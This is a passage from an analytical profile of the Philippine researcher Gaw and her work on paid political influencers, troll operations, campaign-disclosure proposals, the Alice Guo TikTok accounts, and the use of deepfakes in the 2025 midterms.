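The interviews support the first and last of these points best, because the workers knew from experience how their teams operated and how they hid. The claim about relationships with voters is weaker. No voters took part in the study, and the claim comes largely from people who sell the service and judge their success by likes, shares and comments. One strategist said that operations guarantee clients an agreed number of these, so the operations themselves produced part of the apparent response.

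The brokerage study shows what the earlier estimate of 600 million to 1.5 billion pesos leaves out, though it doesn't test whether any of the 1,425 accounts took money. The estimate excludes the wages of leads, analysts and troll managers, as well as most troll accounts, which generally had too few followers to count as influencers. Bayawan, however, was trying to build his fake accounts up to 10,000 followers, the earlier study's minimum on Facebook, so a successful fake could have entered its data as an influencer.

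## What does she argue in public, and what has she said about AI?

Gaw has written for general readers and given interviews since at least 2020. Her main complaint has changed little in that time. She argues that people who worry about online manipulation concentrate on individual false posts and pay too little attention to the platforms and politicians that make manipulation worthwhile. In her early articles she said YouTube should act. She added campaign regulators after the 2022 election and, by 2025, the public.

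### YouTube as the new television

In 2020, after Congress refused to renew ABS-CBN's franchise, Soriano and Gaw argued in Rappler against dismissing pro-government YouTubers as trolls. They thought the label didn't capture the "greyness" of videos that mix news, jokes and propaganda and leave viewers with no settled standard for judging them. They also doubted that media literacy, a popular remedy, would be enough, because such videos make it harder for anyone to say what counts as news.

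In their later Rappler article on the "Marcos history" searches, Soriano and Gaw wrote that YouTube acts only under public pressure. They gave the example of Holocaust denial, which YouTube came to treat as hate speech and remove. Flattering videos about the Marcos dictatorship fit no such category, so they wanted YouTube to adopt a broader definition of objectionable content. They also urged journalists, teachers and activists to build a "counter-network".

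A broader definition would give YouTube more power over political speech, and Soriano and Gaw don't say what the limits of that power should be. A rule broad enough to cover a nostalgic video about the elder Marcos might also cover an amateur's attack on his son. The counter-network is safer, but it might not reach many people, since YouTube rarely recommended existing videos from news and historical organisations.

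Gaw was blunter in Rappler's documentary about pro-Marcos vloggers, released after Marcos won. According to CMFR, she called YouTube the new radio and television, and more "immersive" than Facebook. She said that people now treat vloggers with almost the same attention and respect as journalists, and that the vloggers post so much that their videos form a "meta-narrative" that is hard to correct. Gaw concluded that YouTube was not doing enough, although the company says it supports journalists and good information.

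Gaw's team later proposed stricter rules about campaign spending, but those would not affect these vloggers, whose money came from YouTube.

### Making campaigns declare their influencers

In their 2023 report on the election, Gaw and colleagues argue that Philippine campaign rules are still written as if candidates win people over by buying advertisements. They think candidates now also practise "approval buying", a play on vote buying. A campaign hires influencers to show enthusiasm, uses trolls and inflates the visible signs of popularity, so that support looks wider than it is. Gaw and colleagues believe this persuades people better than television advertisements or celebrity endorsements, because viewers can see that those are contrived. They did not test this, and their cost estimate doesn't depend on it.

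Candidates must file a Statement of Contributions and Expenditures with the Commission on Elections (Comelec). Gaw and colleagues want the statement to cover spending beyond advertising, including payments to influencers and vloggers, with supporting documents. They also want influencers to register as independent contractors and file taxes on the work, which would give Comelec a second record to compare with the candidate's own.

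To address vloggers whom no campaign pays, Gaw and colleagues ask social media companies to check whether their creator payment programmes reward people who take part in covert campaigns, and to take away those people's verified status and advertising income. They want public relations firms to favour influencers who are open about political work. They ask reporters to keep following the trade in covert campaigns between elections and in local politics, where it gets less coverage. They also suggest that civic groups work with communities where influence operations have become a way to earn a living, partly because researchers need those communities' trust.

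Some of the law they want may already exist. One example is Comelec's 2021 order on "social media associates", which Gaw's team says no candidate has obeyed. In a May 2024 article from PCIJ, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, the former elections commissioner Luie Tito Guia cited Section 112 of the older Omnibus Election Code, which requires "every person or firm" that receives campaign money to file a sworn report on the contract. Guia considers paid influencers to be contractors. If he is right, influencers who took a candidate's money in 2022 without reporting it broke the law.

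The article doesn't quote Gaw, but it helps separate two problems that her team's proposals combine: people ignore the duty to report, and the law sets no limit on what candidates may spend on influencers. Guia agreed that setting a limit would take a new law. Comelec's chairman, George Garcia, told reporters the same month that without such a law "it's free for all". He wanted Congress to extend the limits on television, radio and newspaper campaigning to social media, and to make candidates tell Comelec how much they pay each influencer.

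Informants in Gaw's election study said that contracts were normally unwritten. If so, even a well-enforced duty to declare them would achieve little. In the Inquirer story *Comelec eyes presumption of paid endorsement of influencers*, Garcia said he had asked a committee to work out how Comelec could presume that a candidate had paid for an endorsement, because endorsers kept insisting that they got nothing. The committee, Kontra Bigay, fights vote buying, so the commission seems to have reached a view close to the report's idea of "approval buying", possibly independently.

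With a presumption of payment, Comelec would not have to look for a paper trail, but volunteers could not easily prove that nobody paid them. Registration and tax records seem fairer, though they would mostly identify people who were willing to register.

### What influencers do after an election

In March 2024, Gaw and Aries Arugay, a political scientist at UP Diliman, published a paper with the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore. They write that after the vote, influencers go on to defend the policies of the politician they backed, spread disinformation about that politician's opponents, or fight with influencers who used to be on their side (Gaw and Arugay, 2024).

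The amount of this work depends on the president. Mocha Uson and the bloggers RJ Nieto and Carlos Munda received government positions under Duterte. His government also gave influencers press accreditation and let them choose their own messages. Marcos kept only a few of his influencers, and many never got official media access to him. When the Marcos and Duterte families fell out, their influencers also turned on each other, which Gaw and Arugay call "influencer wars".

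They also point out that Philippine politicians have long rewarded supporters with appointments and favours as well as money. This is a problem for the disclosure rules that Gaw's team had proposed the year before. A statement of campaign expenses would not show a government job given six months after the vote, and an influencer who hoped for such a job could truthfully say that nobody had paid them.

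The paper has less evidence for this part than for the election itself, because the team's data on accounts stop in May 2022. Gaw and Arugay also state the earlier results more confidently than Gaw and her co-authors did in the original study. They describe the 1,425 accounts as "identified to be part of influence operations", but the original study only presumed that these influencers worked on commission.

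Gaw and Arugay called the lack of regulation "clear and wide" and warned that without clear rules by the end of 2024, influence operations were certain to shape the 2025 midterm elections. In April 2025, TikTok removed three covert influence networks, with 189 accounts in total, that targeted Filipinos before the vote. But these seem to have been fake accounts rather than established influencers, and their removal doesn't show that they changed any result.

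### The Alice Guo fan accounts

Alice Guo posted a YouTube video called "A Day with Alice Guo" less than a month before voters elected her mayor of Bamban, a town in Tarlac province. PCIJ says the video shows her having breakfast, signing papers and collecting eggs on a chicken farm, and that she appears at a campaign rally and asks for votes only in the last scene.

Two years later, the Senate investigated her over alleged links to offshore gaming operators, which run online gambling for customers abroad. She denied the allegations. In June 2025, a Manila court ruled that she was Chinese and had never been qualified to be mayor. She also faces charges including money laundering and human trafficking.

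In May 2025, VERA Files reported that 45 TikTok accounts showed signs of a coordinated campaign to improve Guo's image during the 2024 inquiry. The accounts posted edited clips of her eating taho (a soft tofu snack), dancing with indigenous people and going to local festivals. Hanopol and colleagues interviewed Gaw for a follow-up that July.

Gaw recognised the method from 2022, when stan accounts showed Marcos praying and spending time with his family. She called the Guo accounts an "à la carte" influence operation, contrasting it with the larger ones of earlier elections. She presumably meant that a politician can now commission one tactic without the others. She worried that other controversial figures might copy it if it worked for Guo. She also thought the clips might fill gaps in what people knew about Guo, and that ordinary users would find it very hard to recognise them as propaganda.

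TikTok told VERA Files that it had found no "strong evidence of any coordinated inauthentic behaviors" among the 45 accounts. It had banned two of them for impersonation, but wouldn't say which two or what they had done. By the time of the July story, 33 accounts were still active, and VERA Files counted the other 12 as deleted by their owners, though the two banned accounts are probably among those 12.

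TikTok can judge better than Gaw or VERA Files whether the same people ran these accounts, because it can see data that outsiders can't, such as which devices people use to log in. But it also has an interest in finding nothing wrong, and it published no evidence that others could check. Its answer was also narrow, because TikTok allows fan accounts that say what they are, and 45 openly labelled accounts could all serve one client without pretending to be anything else. The deletions don't settle the question, since a paid operator and an embarrassed fan would both have reason to delete an account after a news story about it.

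Gaw's remarks don't establish that the Guo accounts are an influence operation either, though it is reasonable to suspect they are. Her team defines covert influence operations as organised and well funded, and the July story doesn't identify an organiser or a source of money. One of the accounts, with more than 24,600 followers, also posted about Duterte's youngest daughter and the Spanish royal family. Gaw said it might belong to "a bigger universe of fandom around political accounts", which would fit either a real fan or someone collecting followers by any means available. Her point that viewers can't tell the difference holds whether or not the accounts are an influence operation.

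It also fits her other research. Newsbytes.PH, covering a webinar on her work with Bunquin, reported that Filipinos increasingly encounter politics in places they visit for jokes and lifestyle news. People who go to TikTok for entertainment don't check whether a clip of a mayor at a festival is campaign material.

When asked what could be done, Gaw said, "Maybe then it's a cultural intervention", and added that Filipinos "need to have higher expectations for politicians". This is much vaguer than her advice to Comelec, and she didn't say how to bring it about. But her research gives a reason for the suggestion. In their study of the people who run influence operations, Gaw, Agonos and colleagues (2025) call these operations "logical extensions of existing political infrastructures". If voters reward a politician for seeming sweet and approachable, someone will always be willing to supply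 the videos, even after 45 accounts are removed.

### Her record on AI

Gaw does not appear to have taken a public position on deepfakes or generative AI. In their *New Media & Society* article, Gaw and colleagues mention deepfakes only in a list of manipulation tools. Her published comments on the Guo accounts, two months after the midterms, are about edited clips of a real person, not fabricated ones. She has criticised recommender systems, which are AI in the broad sense, since her Netflix thesis, but her view of synthetic video cannot be inferred from that.

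Tsek.ph, a coalition of Philippine fact-checking groups, identified 35 separate claims based on altered media during the 2025 campaign, between 11 February and 10 May. *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025) reported that 11 of them probably used deepfake technology. In one, the president's wife seemed to dance in a campaign video for Duterte's Senate candidates. In another, Sara Duterte seemed to give a speech in Mandarin. Some of the 11 had little to do with the election and used famous faces to promote scams or products.

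The other 24 were simpler fakes. For example, the comedian Vice Ganda had endorsed one Senate candidate, Benhur Abalos, and people re-edited the video so that he seemed to endorse 12 others. Lanuza, who worked with Gaw on the 2022 study, and colleagues likewise describe the use of generative AI in the midterms as "nascent".

The 35 items include only altered media that fact-checkers noticed, so 11 out of 35 isn't a share of all false claims in the campaign. It also doesn't show how many people saw each item. Gaw doesn't seem to have commented on the figures.

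In the midterms, Comelec required campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and Congress may go further. House Bill 9465, the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, also covers undisclosed AI-generated images, video and audio. The House passed it in June 2026 by 286 votes to three. But in August, Cepeda (2026) reported in *Fake news bill in Philippines* that the responsible Senate committee had no chairman and had not begun to discuss the Senate's own bills on the subject.

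The bill's lead author is Sandro Marcos, the president's son. According to Hanopol and colleagues, TikTok stan accounts had made him into a teenage heartthrob. Under the bill, people who knowingly create, finance or direct harmful false information would face six to 12 years in prison. Critics quoted by Cepeda worry that officials would use the law against dissenters. Gaw has apparently not commented on the bill.
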